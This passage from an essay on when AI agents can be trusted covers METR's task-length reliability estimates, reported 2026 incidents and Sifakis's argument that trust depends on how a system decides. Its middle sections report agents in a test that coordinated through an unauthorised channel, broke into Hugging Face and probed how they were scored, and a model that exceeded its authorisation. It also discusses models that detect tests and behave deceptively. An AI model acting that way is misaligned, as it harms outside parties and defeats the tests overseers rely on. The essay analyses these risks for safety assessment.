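Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping markets of agents separate from the open internet and real financial systems, and having people check outputs before they take effect. These precautions are reasonable, but agents that have to wait for a person are less autonomous.

### What capable agents have done so far

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026 it estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a general model from Anthropic, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. At an 80 per cent success rate, the limit was only about 3 hours.

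These two numbers give a rough idea of how quickly length must fall as the required reliability rises. METR's method assumes that the odds of success on a task of length *t* follow a curve of the form

odds = (*h*/*t*)*ᵏ*,

where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of four to one, so if *h* is 16 hours, *k* is about 0.83. The same curve gives a length of about 4 minutes for 99 per cent success and 14 seconds for 99.9 per cent. Those figures lie far outside what METR's tasks can measure, and failing at a programming task is usually harmless. Even so, a model that can sometimes do two days' work may still be unreliable for a few minutes at a time, so impressive ability is a poor reason to trust a system with a dangerous job.

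A different concern arose in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI published its own report the same month, and paused some of its training for two weeks.

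In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These incidents support Aguirre's point about scope. A driverless taxi can fail badly, but only in the ways a vehicle on a street can, while the OpenAI agents harmed a company unconnected to their test. The incidents also make it less certain that ordinary software can limit a broad system's authority. A limit on payments works well against a model that makes mistakes, but it may not be enough against one that is skilled at finding weaknesses in software and has a reason to look for them.

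The intrusion is weaker evidence for the patchwork hypothesis. It shows that agents can coordinate in ways their developers did not intend, but these agents were broadly trained, so it does not show that narrow ones can become general by working together. Two incidents also cannot establish how often general agents exceed their authority, because nobody has published how many comparable tests went well. Tests stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some reason for confidence in testing. Measured by deaths, MCAS, a simple system, has so far done far more harm than either incident.

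### Judging a system by what it does or by how it decides

Sifakis believes that trust in an AI agent depends on how it decides as well as on what it does. He imagines an AI that passes the ordinary driving test. Nobody would let it drive for that reason alone, but we let people drive once they pass because we assume they have a mental model of the world, understand the traffic rules and can judge an unforeseen situation. Similarly, an AI might do as well as a student in the final medical exams and still lack the judgement and accountability that patients expect from a doctor.

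The driving test is weak evidence by itself. A learner may drive 15 miles with the examiner, while American police record roughly one crashed vehicle for every 300,000 miles. The test can reveal an incompetent driver, but it cannot measure a crash rate that low. People who can handle a roundabout usually also know not to drive into a crowd, and the examiner relies on this.

An obvious reply is that we trust aircraft and medicines for what they do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. An autopilot has no sense of responsibility, and passengers don't want it to have one. Sifakis accepts that all the essential properties of traditional systems concern their behaviour, so he has to explain why AI should be different.

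The reply works less well for aircraft than for medicines, because regulators examine an aircraft's design as well as its record. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash, and its record in that time showed little sign of the danger. But an engineer who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor could have predicted what a faulty reading would do. How a system decides therefore matters, though in this case the important facts were which information it used and how much authority it had. Engineers could check both without asking whether MCAS understood anything.

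Medicines are a better example of trust based on results, but a pill is the same in the trial as in the pharmacy, and it can't detect that it is being tested. The same is true of a narrow braking controller as long as nobody changes its software, but it may not be true of a general agent. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which language models behaved deceptively, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently investigating the test itself. If a system can recognise a test, its good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Sifakis's demand is therefore much more convincing for general agents than for narrow machines.

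Sifakis defines an agent as dishonest if it asserts something that it knows to be false, so testing for honesty requires access to what the agent knows. He would store its knowledge, goals and norms explicitly so that testers can inspect them. This could reveal a lie, but not an error in the knowledge that the network supplied. He describes explicit knowledge as a potential way to make up for weak safety guarantees, and says that current AI systems don't provide the necessary access.

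He nevertheless concludes that people should not deploy a system where trust is essential unless they can verify the required cognitive properties. This seems too strict for narrow machines, because it would rule out Waymo's taxis, which injure people much less often than human drivers do. An examiner who has watched a learner drive 15 miles has to make assumptions about them, but Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, and this record can replace many of those assumptions on similar streets.

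At 2,000 letters a day, the hospital could collect a comparable record of 30,000 checked decisions for its letter sorter in 15 days. But if the hospital then allowed the model to ring patients and change their appointments, that record would be very weak evidence of what the model might say on the telephone.
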